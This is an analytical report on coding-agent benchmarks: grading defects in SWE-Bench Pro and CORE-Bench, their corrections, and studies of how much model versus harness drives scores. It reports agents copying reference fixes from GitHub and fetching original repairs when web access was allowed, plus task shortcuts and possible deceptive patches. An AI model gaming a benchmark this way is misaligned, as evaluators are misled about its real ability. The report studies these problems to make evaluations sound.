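An earlier audit by the company Datacurve ran ten model configurations three times each on 30 of the tasks and had a language model judge the patches. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, it found that SWE-Bench Pro's graders rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of incorrect ones. If every model faced that rejection rate, even a perfect one would score only 76%, below the 80.3% that OpenAI reported. The discrepancy might be due to the small sample, the judge's mistakes or models that had access to the original repairs.

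*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a corrected version. AI agents flagged suspicious tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking them. Of the 731 tasks, the researchers repaired 391 and discarded 89, leaving 642. The table counts each of these 480 repaired or discarded tasks once, under its main defect.

| Defect | Repaired | Discarded | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
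| Faulty grader or run environment | 228 | 19 | Correct work fails |
| Tests check something the task never states | 119 | 22 | Correct work fails |
| Task description contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 | Correct work fails |
| Tests too weak or checking incidental details | 1 | 33 | Incomplete work can pass |
| Task description gives away the solution | 18 | 4 | Task is too easy |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Varies |

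The defects that usually make correct work fail account for 403 of the 480 tasks. For 223 tasks, though, the researchers changed only grading files, often to run fewer irrelevant tests, and such a fault may affect a result only occasionally. The old benchmark therefore didn't necessarily grade two-thirds of its tasks wrongly. OpenAI's 30% is compatible with the two-thirds figure because it counts tasks that reviewers judged to be broken, which is a stricter standard.

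Every configuration failed a task from vuls, a security scanner, because the instructions omitted one rule. The agent has to make vuls list the applications installed on a Mac. In the hidden test, vuls can't read an application's name and has to use the name of its folder, Sample.app. Two configurations did this and reported "Sample.app", but the test accepts only "Sample" because the original programmers had removed the ending. The instructions didn't mention removing it and even said to preserve names exactly. After the engineers added the missing rule, all five systems that tried the task succeeded.

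The engineers did not change the hidden test. Their general policy was to correct the instructions rather than the tests, and to discard a task if stating the missing requirement would give away the solution. Before accepting a rewritten task, they had a second engineer solve it from the new text without seeing the old task or the original repair. This checks fairness much better than rerunning the original repair.

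Faults in the grading code would have made some tasks unfair even with perfect instructions and tests. The parser for Jest, a tool for testing JavaScript, attributed some tests to the wrong file and dropped failures, which affected 47 tasks. It also cut off test titles at the first parenthesis. For some Python tasks, the test program automatically started as many as 128 parallel workers for a small file, crashed and reported that it had run no tests. The researchers limited it to four workers. In 44 other runs, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 edited a sample-data file that the hidden tests also needed to change, so the grader couldn't install the tests and recorded a failure.

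The old setup also inflated scores. One leading model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the researchers blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 are worth almost 16 percentage points on a 731-task benchmark. Ordinary variation between runs may explain some of the losses, but Dan and colleagues cite a separate repair project, *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, whose results suggest that variation wasn't the main cause. After that project blocked leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures and only 15 failures became passes.

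Copying is also the easiest way to pass a faulty test. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task from flipt, a program that switches software features on and off. The original programmers had mistakenly made "is not one of" behave like "is one of", and the hidden tests counted that behavior as correct, so a correct solution failed and a copy of the original code would pass.

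In the new version, an agent can reach only the server that runs its model, so it can't search the web for a repair. The researchers also removed later project history from the containers. Epoch AI takes similar precautions when it runs SWE-bench Verified.

The new version also grades each patch in a fresh container. Previously, the grader ran in the container where the agent had worked, so changes outside the patch could affect the result. Dan and colleagues found several attempts that passed in the agent's container but failed in the fresh one. These measures can't stop a model from using a fix it memorised in training, and the researchers still have to inspect patches for deceptive changes.

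With the repaired tasks and stricter rules, scores ranged from 87.2% to 99.4%. The grader accepted whatever patch existed at the 50-minute limit, so 65 of the 78 Gemini 3.8 Flash runs that ran out of time still passed. The researchers also ran three models in other harnesses, and these models mostly scored about the same in each.

The corrected scores may still be slightly too high. One of the two AI audits examined failed attempts, so it could find wrong failures but not wrong passes. The researchers classified 34 tasks, or 4.7% of the original benchmark, as having weak tests. OpenAI's agents had named weak tests as the main problem in 4.1% of tasks, and its human reviewers in 9.4%. If the human reviewers were right, some incomplete solutions may still pass.

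### One model at 42%, 78% and 95%

CORE-Bench Hard gives an agent the code and data from a scientific paper, and the agent must run the code and report particular results. Its main test set has 45 tasks. The benchmark is part of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests models and harnesses under shared conditions (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*).

The leaderboard team first reported a score of 42% for Claude Opus 4.5 in its own harness, CORE-Agent. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code, where it scored 78% with the same automatic grading. He also found faults in the grader. The team then checked the disputed answers by hand, accepted eight that the grader had rejected, and removed one task whose data was no longer online, which raised the score to 95%.

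The harness change added 36 points and the regrading added 17. A reader who saw only the 42% and 95% scores might credit Claude Code with the whole 53-point gain. The team also describes manual checks only for the Claude Code run, so the two scores were graded to different standards.

Many of the wrong failures came from the way the grader handled numbers. The builders had run each paper's code three times and calculated a range in which a further result should fall 95% of the time. For three runs with mean m and standard deviation s, the standard formula is

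m ± 4.30 × s × √(1 + 1/3)

or roughly five standard deviations either side of the mean. If the three runs gave exactly the same number, s is zero and the range shrinks to a single value. An agent whose answer differed in the last decimal place, perhaps because its computer rounded differently, then failed. The grader was therefore strictest with the most reproducible papers. Other questions allowed more than one reasonable answer, but the grader accepted only one.

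Regrading failed answers can only raise a score. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, later examined the passes too. They found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20, with four tasks in both groups. In the tasks with shortcuts, an agent could get the answer from material already in the files, without reproducing the results of the paper the task was based on. Some of the passes counted in the 95% may therefore have been undeserved.

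Nadgir and colleagues removed or corrected the affected tasks and added ten new ones. On the resulting 39 tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 89.7% in Claude Code and 82.1% in CORE-Agent, a difference of three tasks. The smaller gap can't be attributed entirely to the regrading, since the tasks had also changed and the model used extended reasoning only in Claude Code. But the original 36-point gap clearly wasn't a stable measure of what Claude Code adds.

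### Why the last few failures need checking

When CORE-Bench came out, the best agents scored around 20%. They often failed because they couldn't get the right software versions to work together, so they rarely produced a correct answer that the grader could wrongly reject. Nadgir and colleagues say weaker agents also seldom got far enough to use the shortcuts.

The share of a model's recorded failures that are really the grader's fault is

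βa / [βa + (1 − α)(1 − a)]

Suppose the grader wrongly fails 5% of correct work and never passes incorrect work. If a model is right 20% of the time, about 1% of its recorded failures are actually correct work. If a model is right 95% of the time, the figure is 49%, because it has few real failures. Regrading Opus 4.5's work on CORE-Bench removed about three-quarters of its recorded failures.

Grading faults can also affect how the leading models rank. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 99.1%, a difference of two tasks. One faulty test could halve that lead. Dan and colleagues themselves advise against treating such small gaps as differences in ability.

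Opus 5 failed only four of the 642 tasks, so reviewers can read every failure. They would have to check the other 638 to look for answers wrongly marked as passes.

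## How much of a difference between two scores comes from the harness?

Claude Code first seemed to add 36 points to Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench Hard, but on the corrected tasks it added about eight. Both figures compare one model in two harnesses. To measure the effect of harnesses more broadly, researchers run several models in several harnesses and calculate how much of the variation in scores comes from the model and how much from the harness. Two studies did this with tasks from SWE-bench Verified and got nearly opposite results. In the scores that Zhang and colleagues published, the harness accounts for 88% of the variation. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, attributes 14% to it.

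### Splitting up a grid of scores

Suppose that every model in a study runs in every harness on the same tasks. The score y of model m in harness h can be written as a sum of four parts:

yₘₕ = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ

Here μ is the average of all the scores. The model effect αₘ is the model's average score minus μ, and the harness effect βₕ is the harness's average score minus μ. The *interaction* γₘₕ is what remains of the score after subtracting μ and both effects. It is positive when a model does better in a particular harness than the two averages predict.

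Squaring the parts and adding them up over every cell of the grid gives

Σ(yₘₕ − μ)² = Σαₘ² + Σβₕ² + Σγₘₕ²

Dividing each term on the right by the total on the left gives that term's share of the variation. The split is exact only because every model ran in every harness. If each configuration runs more than once, a fourth term can measure the random variation between runs. Otherwise, that variation is included in the interaction term.

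Zhang and colleagues tested three models in each of three harnesses, running each combination twice on 100 tasks. They chose GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 because their scores on a public coding leaderboard were within a point of each other. The "minimal" harness kept the whole history, passed on raw error messages and didn't retry failed tool calls. The "improved" harness shortened the history, offered fewer tools and retried failed calls. The "full" harness also checked the model's work at each step, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier state. The table gives the average pass rates in percent.

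| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

The model effects are small (+0.1, +0.9 and −0.9), since the three model averages lie within two points of each other. The harness effects are −4.9, −0.1 and +5.1. For GLM-5.1 in the full harness, adding these effects to the overall average gives a predicted score of 58.1 + 0.1 + 5.1, or about 63.2. It scored 65.5, which leaves an interaction of +2.3. Kimi K2.6 scored 1.7 points below its predicted score in the same harness.

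The squared effects, each counted once for every cell it applies to, add up to 5.1 for the model, 150.1 for the harness and 16.3 for the interaction, out of a total of 171.4. The model therefore accounts for 3% of the total, the harness for 88%, and the interaction together with noise for 9%. Very little of that 9% seems to be rerun noise, since the two runs of a configuration never differed by more than one point.

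### The claim that the harness matters more

Zhang and colleagues use the grid to support what they call the Binding Constraint Thesis, which is that the harness often affects the score more than the model does. They limit this claim to long tasks and to leading models of similar ability.

They also say their thesis would be refuted if an experiment on long tasks with comparable models found more variance across models than across harnesses. They calculate the harness variance by taking the variance of each model's scores across harnesses and averaging over the models. For the model variance, they take the variance across models within each harness and average over the harnesses. In their own grid, the harness variance is 18.5 squared points and the model variance is 2.4, a ratio of 7.8.

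This ratio is easy to misread because the interaction counts in both averages. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, prove that the harness figure is larger exactly when the harness's main effect, Σβₕ², exceeds the model's, Σαₘ². Zhang and colleagues also state the thesis in a weaker form, in which the harness and the interaction together outweigh the model. A grid that split 45% model, 30% harness and 25% interaction would satisfy this weaker form but also meet the condition for refuting the thesis.

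A larger problem is how the researchers chose "comparable" models. They picked models with nearly equal leaderboard scores, and such models will usually differ little when tested again. The design therefore comes close to ensuring that models account for only a small share of the score differences. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that leaderboard scores themselves depend on harnesses and that the field needs a better test of comparability.

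This experiment gives good evidence of a harness effect, since all three models scored between 8.5 and 13 points higher with the full harness than with the minimal one. But the full harness may still have lowered the models' scores, because every attempt was limited to 50 steps and every reply to 4,096 tokens. The best score with the full harness, 65.5%, is below the 69.4% that the largest Nemotron reached on the whole benchmark with little more than a command line.

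### Do the six ranking reversals mean anything?

GPT-5.4 scores highest in the minimal harness, Kimi K2.6 in the improved one and GLM-5.1 in the full one. Zhang and colleagues compared each pair of models across each pair of harnesses, and the order reversed in six of the nine comparisons. They cite this as evidence that the interaction between model and harness is too large to ignore.

Six reversals out of nine is less impressive than it sounds, because if the models were equally good and each harness ranked them at random, that many would appear 47% of the time. Six is also the most the grid could have shown. Each of the three pairs of models either keeps the same order across all three harnesses, which gives no reversals, or changes order, which gives exactly two.

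Three of the six reversals also depend on a gap of half a point, the difference made by one task in one of the two runs. Kimi K2.6 leads GPT-5.4 by that much in the improved harness, and GLM-5.1 leads Kimi K2.6 by that much in the minimal one. Both pairs were tied in the first run, so that run alone has only three reversals.

Those three changes of order recurred in the second run. GPT-5.4 beat GLM-5.1 in the minimal and improved harnesses but lost to it in the full one, and Kimi K2.6 beat GLM-5.1 in the improved harness but lost to it in the full one. The changes are probably real for these 100 tasks.

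Whether a gap between two models' scores would appear on another 100 tasks depends on how often the models succeed on different tasks. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for neighbouring entries near the top of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, there were typically 61 tasks out of 500 that only one of the two had solved. That rate would give about 12 such tasks in 100. If the two models are equally good, each of the 12 is equally likely to go to either model, and the gap between their scores has a standard error of √12, or about 3.5 points. Averaging two runs could lower this to 2.5 at best, because a second run reduces luck within a task but doesn't add new tasks.

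The largest gap between two models in any one harness is five points, between GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 in the full harness. The largest change in a gap is 7.5 points, for the same pair, between the improved harness and the full one. A change combines the errors of two gaps, so its standard error is roughly 3.5 to 5 points. The 7.5-point change is about 1.5 to 2.1 standard errors and is the largest of nine changes, so it doesn't establish that any of the reversals would hold on new tasks. The ten-point average gain from better harnesses is much more likely to hold, since all three models improved.

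### Leaderboards where the model matters more

Bulut worked from 166 public SWE-bench Verified runs and estimated abilities instead of comparing pass rates directly. The method comes from educational testing, where it separates how able a student is from how hard the questions are. If p is the probability that a run solves a given task, then

log[p / (1 − p)] = constant + model + harness + pair − difficulty of the task

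The left side is the *log-odds* of success. "Pair" is the part of a run's ability that its model and harness, taken separately, don't explain. It includes the interaction between the two, but also luck and any unrecorded differences between runs, such as a newer version of the harness.

Over all 166 runs, Bulut attributes 53% of the variance in ability to the model, 38% to the harness and 9% to the particular pairing of the two. He distrusts this split because 93 of the 111 models ran in only one harness and 39 of the 65 harnesses ran only one model. If a company submits its own harness once, with a model that nobody else has tested, a good result could come from either the harness or the model. The split then depends mostly on the statistical method's starting assumptions rather than on the data.

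To avoid this, Bulut kept only runs whose model appeared in at least two harnesses and whose harness ran at least two models. That left 35 runs across ten models and ten harnesses. The model accounts for 81% of the variance, the harness for 14% and the model-harness pair for 5%. The intervals are wide, at 54% to 93% for the model, 2% to 39% for the harness and 2% to 14% for the pair. The test for an overall harness effect was not statistically significant in this group.

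The estimate from Terminal-Bench 2.0 is more precise because more of its models were run in several harnesses. Across 143 runs and 62,682 attempts, the model accounts for 88% of the differences in score, the harness for 8% (interval 4% to 14%), and the particular pairing of the two for 4%.

Two checks support the result. Bulut estimated model abilities on Terminal-Bench without any runs from Terminus 2, the benchmark's own reference harness. Across 25 models, the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the models' results in Terminus 2. He also held back some runs and predicted their pass rates. On SWE-bench Verified, when the remaining data included both the model and the harness, but never together, his predictions were off by 7.4 points on average. The average of the same model's other runs was off by 7.2 points, so knowing the harness gave no advantage. On Terminal-Bench, knowing the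 harness helped a little, reducing the error from 4.9 points to 4.1.

A factor that explains a small share of the variance can still have a large effect. In the 35 SWE-bench runs, the harness's 14% corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.92 in log-odds. A harness one standard deviation better than average would raise a model's chance of solving a task from 50% to about 72%. The harness's share is small only because the models differ even more. The full set of runs spans October 2023 to September 2026, with pass rates from 0.4% to 79.2%.

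Liu and colleagues found a larger role for the harness in an earlier copy of the same leaderboard. For models that appeared in two or more harnesses, the median gap between the best and worst harness was 15.6 points. For harnesses with two or more models, the median gap between the best and worst model was 12.0 points. Repeat submissions of the same model in the same harness typically differed by 5.4 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which appeared in nine harnesses, solved 168 tasks in the worst and 317 in the best.

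The ranges of 15.6 and 12.0 don't show that harnesses matter more than models. A range tends to grow with the number of entries in it, and the models that a team chooses to run in one harness may be more alike than models across the whole leaderboard. When Liu and colleagues fitted separate model and harness effects to 20 connected configurations, the model effects spanned 47.9 points and the harness effects 37.6. They conclude that model and harness effects are of similar size, and warn against treating the ranges as shares of variance.

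The labels are unreliable too. Only 61 of the 134 submissions clearly named a single model. Three submissions by the company EPAM list the same model and harness but solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks, presumably because EPAM changed the harness between submissions. Bulut also found two runs whose task-by-task files contradicted their reported scores, including one whose file marked every task as failed. Keeping these two runs would have made the pair variance more than five times as large.

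The two analyses mostly agree that a harness's effect on the score depends on the model. Liu and colleagues tested nine such interactions and found six significant after correcting for the number of tests. For example, EPAM's harness did better than another harness, Agentless, when both ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but worse when both ran GPT-4o, so no fixed correction for the harness could recover how the models compare. Bulut also rejects the assumption that model and harness effects add up. But when he compared pairs of models that had run in the same two harnesses, switching harness reversed the models' order in only two of 15 comparisons, both with small gaps.

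### Gaps of 34 to 48 points

Some of the largest published harness effects come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task selection, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in the leaderboard's own generalist harness. With the same switch, GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12% and o4-mini fell by nearly 48 points. Zhang and colleagues cite all three results and point out that these gaps are much larger than the differences between models within either harness.

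SWE-agent is built for coding, whereas the generalist harness uses the same general-purpose tools and prompts on every benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues report that the specialised harness won 11 of 12 comparisons on SWE-bench Verified Mini and nine of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, though the generalist was cheaper in 20 of the 24. The 34-point gap therefore measures the points lost by using a general harness for a specialised job. A user choosing between two good coding harnesses shouldn't expect a difference of that size.

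The effect of the harness on this leaderboard also depends on the model. On Online Mind2Web, which tests agents on live websites, Claude models did better in the Browser-Use harness and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct. Comparing the models only in Browser-Use would therefore have favoured Claude.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, asked how far such effects undermine rankings. They define reliability as the squared correlation between the measured scores and the scores one would get by averaging over all similar tasks and harnesses. For ranking models on one benchmark with n tasks and k harnesses, it is

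R = V / (V + T/n + C/k + E/(n × k))

V is the variance between models, T is the variance from models being better at different tasks, C is the variance from models suiting different harnesses, and E is the remaining variance. Adding tasks shrinks T/n and the last term but not C/k, so a benchmark run in one harness would still rank models partly by how well they suit that harness, even with unlimited tasks.

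On the leaderboard's nine benchmarks, the reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. Rankings of complete systems, each a model in a particular harness, were much more reliable on the same data, from 0.935 to 0.994, because a good match between model and harness then counts as part of what is being measured. Adding unlimited tasks to Online Mind2Web would raise the reliability of its model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153. When Hardy and colleagues pooled the benchmarks, they found about even odds that overall scores vary more between models than between harnesses.

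Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used the same leaderboard in *Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?* and concluded that harnesses explain more of the variation in performance than models do. Their initial regression predicted performance, in log-odds, from the benchmark and the logarithm of the price of the run, and accounted for about 52% of the variation. Adding the identity of the harness to this regression improved the fit more than adding the identity of the model.

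Their question differs from Bulut's because they hold price constant. If more expensive models are generally stronger, controlling for price removes part of the difference between models. The finding is therefore about performance at a given price, where the harness can matter a great deal. In the strongest cases, a specialised harness matched the generalist's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. However, most comparisons use the generalist as the baseline, and the specialised harnesses would have looked less impressive against a better one. Many specialised harnesses also ran on only one benchmark, so their effect is hard to separate from the benchmark's.

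Gundlach and colleagues also found that on GAIA, two models chosen at random kept the same order only 58% of the time when both moved from one harness to the other, close to the 50% expected by chance. On SciCode, which tests scientific programming, the order mostly stayed the same.

### Two more controlled grids

Wang and colleagues avoided the gaps in leaderboard data by running five downloadable models in each of five harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex. The 107 tasks covered medical calculations, searches through long patient histories, work with clinical data and the use of hospital websites. Each pairing of model and harness ran three times on every task, so the variance between reruns could be measured separately. Averaged over the four kinds of task, the model accounts for 58% of the variance in scores, the harness for 12%, the interaction between the two for 12% and reruns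 for 18%.

In Zhang and colleagues' test, the model figure was larger than the harness figure on all four kinds of task. The five models differ quite a lot in strength, so this does not refute the thesis, as it would if they were comparable. When Wang and colleagues looked at only three of the models, the harness figure for searches through patient histories was 1.45 times the model figure.

On the calculations and the history searches, the harnesses differed mostly in whether the agent delivered an answer. With one model, the open-source harness ZeroClaw reached the one-hour limit in 50 of 96 attempts at the calculations, while Codex and Claude Code usually produced a gradable answer. Wang and colleagues also compared only the attempts where every harness had produced an answer. In eight of ten cases, the average scores of the best and worst harnesses differed by 0.02 to 0.06 on a scale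 from 0 to 1. The share of attempts that produced an answer differed by as much as 0.54. A large difference between harnesses can therefore come from missing answers, even when the answers they do produce are about equally good.

Dan and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses on the 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2. Mini-swe-agent stops any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode have no such limit, and they have separate tools for reading, searching and editing files in addition to the command line.

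| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The harness barely changed the scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, but both already solve 96% of the tasks, which leaves little room to improve. Inkling scored 5.8 points lower in Pi than in mini-swe-agent, and 7.5 points lower than in OpenCode. The harness had a larger effect on Kimi K3's token use, which was 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent. GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in every harness.

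Dan and colleagues split the variance in whether a single attempt at a task passed or failed. The task accounts for 32%, the model for 2.7%, the harness for 0.3% and the interaction for 0.4%. None of these explains the remaining 65%.

### Why the shares disagree

The table compares the results. The shares for Zhang and colleagues and for Dan and colleagues come from applying the sum of squares to their published pass rates.

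| Data | What the shares divide | Model | Harness | Interaction or pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Scores | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| Wang and colleagues | Scores | 58% | 12% | 12% |
| Dan and colleagues | Scores | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Dan and colleagues, same runs | Single outcomes | 2.7% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Bulut, SWE-bench Verified, all runs | Abilities | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| Bulut, SWE-bench Verified, connected runs | Abilities | 81% | 14% | 5% |
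| Bulut, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Abilities | 88% | 8% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues' results differ from Bulut's mostly because the two studies chose different models. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 20 points lower in each of the three harnesses and nothing else in the grid had changed, the better harnesses would still add exactly as many points to every model. But the shares would become 85% for the model, 14% for the harness and less than 2% for the interaction, close to what Bulut found in his connected SWE-bench runs. A 20-point difference between models is modest on a leaderboard that covers three years of progress.

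On SWE-Bench Pro V2, removing Inkling, the weakest of the three models, lowers the model's share of the variation in scores from 80% to 33%, and raises the harness's share to 17% and the interaction's to 50%. Under a literal reading of Zhang and colleagues' condition, the result for the two remaining models, which are similar, would count against the thesis because the model effect is still larger than the harness effect. But the remaining scores are all within 2.1 points of each other, so these shares mostly reflect noise.

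Including a poor harness in a comparison raises the harness share, the opposite of what a poor model does. If we leave the minimal harness out of Zhang and colleagues' grid, the harness share falls from 88% to 71%, and the average gain from the worse harness to the better one halves, from ten points to five. The harness share is still the larger one because the three models are so similar. Dan and colleagues compared three working products, none deliberately bare, and their harness averages are only three points apart. By contrast, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's generalist harness is very weak, at least on coding tasks.

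The same data give different shares depending on whether the unit is a score or a single outcome. In Dan and colleagues' runs, the model accounts for 80% of the variation in scores but only 2.7% of the variation in single outcomes. About 94% of attempts passed, so a single outcome has a variance of 0.94 × 0.06, or roughly 570 squared percentage points. The nine scores have a variance of only 18, because averaging over 642 tasks removes most of the differences between tasks and most of the luck. Model, harness and interaction together can therefore explain only about 3% of the variation in single outcomes. On this scale, even the harness effect in Zhang and colleagues' grid is about 0.7%. Their 88% is not comparable with Dan and colleagues' 0.3%, because the first is a share of the variation in scores and the second is a share of the variation in single outcomes.

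Log-odds are a third unit for measuring ability. A rise from 94% to 97% roughly doubles the odds of success, as does a rise from 50% to 67%, although the first is a gain of three points and the second a gain of 17. Log-odds therefore give more weight than raw scores to differences near the top and bottom of the scale.

Leaderboards also confound the effects of model and harness. Bulut's estimate of the harness's share fell from 38% to 14% when he dropped the runs in which the two effects couldn't be separated. Even the remaining runs aren't an experiment, because teams choose which models to put in which harnesses and usually adjust one to the other before submitting.

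The share of variance due to the harness depends on the models, harnesses and tasks in a particular study, so even a better study wouldn't find one value that holds for all AI agents. A company choosing among three models with nearly equal leaderboard scores is in much the same position as Zhang and colleagues, and may gain more from a better harness than from a different model. A company still using a model from 2024 is closer to Bulut's case and would probably gain more from replacing the model. For both companies, an estimate of the gain in points would be more useful than a percentage of variance.

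## Do harness differences survive repeated runs and stronger models?

Most comparisons in the previous section ran each configuration once or twice. But before we can attribute a gap in scores to the harness, we need to know how much scores vary between runs of the same configuration.

### How much one setup varies

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary between repeated runs on SWE-bench Verified. According to Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, the experiment covered six agents, each run ten times at each of two temperatures (the setting that controls randomness), for 60,000 attempts in all. The gap between the highest and lowest of a setup's ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the setup. A temperature of zero should make the model choose its most probable output every time, but even at zero the standard deviation between runs was above 1.5 points.

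If the score from one run has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.5, or about 2.1 points. Two runs of the same configuration would then differ by more than 2.1 points about a third of the time, and by more than 4.2 points about one time in twenty. The developer Zhipu AI advertises that its own harness scores 2.4 points higher than Claude Code with the same model. With this much noise, two single runs of an identical setup would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time.

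Scores vary more between runs on a single task, because there are no other tasks to average over. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six pairings of model and harness 52 times each on their flight-delay task. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107 in AUC, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the average scores of the best and worst pairings. When they compared two pairings on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

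Noise can also make two harnesses look as if they suit different tasks. In *GameASG-Bench* (2026), a test of building video games, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 18 of 47 tasks in Claude Code and 18 in Codex, but only ten tasks were solved in both. Each harness may be better at certain games, or the solved tasks may simply vary from run to run. The comparison doesn't include a second run in Claude Code, which might also have solved a different set of 18.

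### Swapping the harness and rerunning it

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared the effect of changing the harness with the variation between identical runs. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-swe-agent and OpenCode, keeping most of the developers' default settings, and repeated many of the runs unchanged. They split the usable tasks in SWE-bench Verified into the 45 that engineers had rated hardest and the other 447. All seven models attempted the hard tasks, and four also attempted the rest.

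The agents had no web access. In early runs with access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the original repair in 312 of 439 attempts, so Liu and Han discarded those runs. The table shows how many of the 45 hard tasks each model solved in each run.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 10 | 11, 11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 18 | 19 (of 43), 20 | 17, 14 (of 44) |
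| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 21, 23 | 19 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 22, 19 | 18, 18 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 23, 24 | 21, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 24, 23 | 27, 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 | 38 |

Each of the three harnesses came first on two models, and Claude Code and mini-swe-agent tied on the seventh, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Averaged over all seven models, the harnesses' scores were within 1.5 points of each other. A single run can be misleading. In its first run, HY4-Preview solved five more tasks in mini-swe-agent than in OpenCode, a gap of 11 points, but in its second run it solved 24 tasks in every harness.

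Liu and Han also counted *flips*, which are tasks that pass in one run and fail in the other. On the hard tasks, the median rerun flipped 13% of outcomes, and so did the median harness swap. Changing the model while keeping the harness flipped 26%.

Equal flip rates can still hide a difference in pass rates. Let p be a model's chance of solving a task in one harness and q its chance in another. A harness swap flips the outcome with probability

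p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

If a task succeeds with probability p in the first harness and q in the second, its outcome flips between two runs in the first with probability 2p(1 − p), and between two runs in the second with probability 2q(1 − q). The flip rate between one run in each harness exceeds the average of these two by exactly (p − q)². If a harness raised the chance of success on every task from 50% to 60%, switching to it would add only one percentage point to the flip rate, too little to detect with 45 tasks.

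The flip rates are better evidence against specialisation. If each harness reliably solved tasks that the other reliably failed, p − q would be close to 1 or −1 on those tasks, and swapping harnesses would flip many more outcomes than rerunning the same one. Liu and Han tested for this directly with the two Qwen models. In 12 cases, exactly one of a pair of harnesses solved the task in each of the two runs. It was the same harness both times in five cases and a different one in seven, which is about what chance would produce.

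The larger pool better measures any general advantage of one harness over another. Averaged over four models, Claude Code scored 0.2 points above mini-swe-agent, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. The average scores were this close even though Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every request, while mini-swe-agent sends about 800 and offers only a command line.

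The average combines small differences in opposite directions. Claude Code was 1.8 and 1.4 points behind on the two Qwen models, and 1.6 and 2.0 points ahead on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Claude Opus 5.5. None of these four gaps clearly differs from zero after correction for multiple comparisons, but the intervals include leads of up to about four points for Claude Code with Opus 5.5. Liu and Han therefore rule out a large general advantage, but not a small one for a particular model.

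They repeated the comparison with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on two other kinds of work. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, the 90% intervals ruled out a gap of more than two points between any two harnesses. On 150 data-analysis questions, Claude Code had the highest score in the first run and the lowest in the second.

These small differences are consistent with the large effects that Lewis, Fan and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues found by removing parts of a harness or shrinking the context window. Liu and Han compared three working products with enough context for most tasks, which is closer to the choice a user makes.

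### Where the harness did matter

The clearest exception in Liu and Han's results is OpenCode with Qwen3.8-27B, which solved 70.1% of tasks in the larger pool. The same model solved 78.2% in Claude Code and 79.3% in mini-swe-agent. The gap of eight to nine points is too large to be noise.

The attempts suggest a cause: how each harness handles a reply that reaches its length limit. OpenCode limits each reply to 32,000 tokens. In 34 attempts, the model reached that limit in its last reply, usually while still reasoning, and OpenCode didn't prompt it to continue. All but one of those attempts failed, and 32 ended before the model had changed any file. Replies also reached Claude Code's limit in 52 attempts, but Claude Code prompted the model to continue, and only one of those attempts ended at the limit.

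When Liu and Han left out tasks on which either harness had reached a limit, OpenCode's deficit shrank to between three and five points. That probably overstates the role of cut-off replies, because removing a group of OpenCode's failures is bound to narrow the gap. Experiments that changed the harness were less conclusive. On 73 affected tasks, raising the limit to 131,000 tokens increased successes from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts (p = 0.076). Giving OpenCode Claude Code's "continue" message raised the pass rate on 41 tasks from 58.5% to 63.4%, which could easily be chance. Cut-off replies probably explain part of the deficit, but how much is unclear from these experiments.

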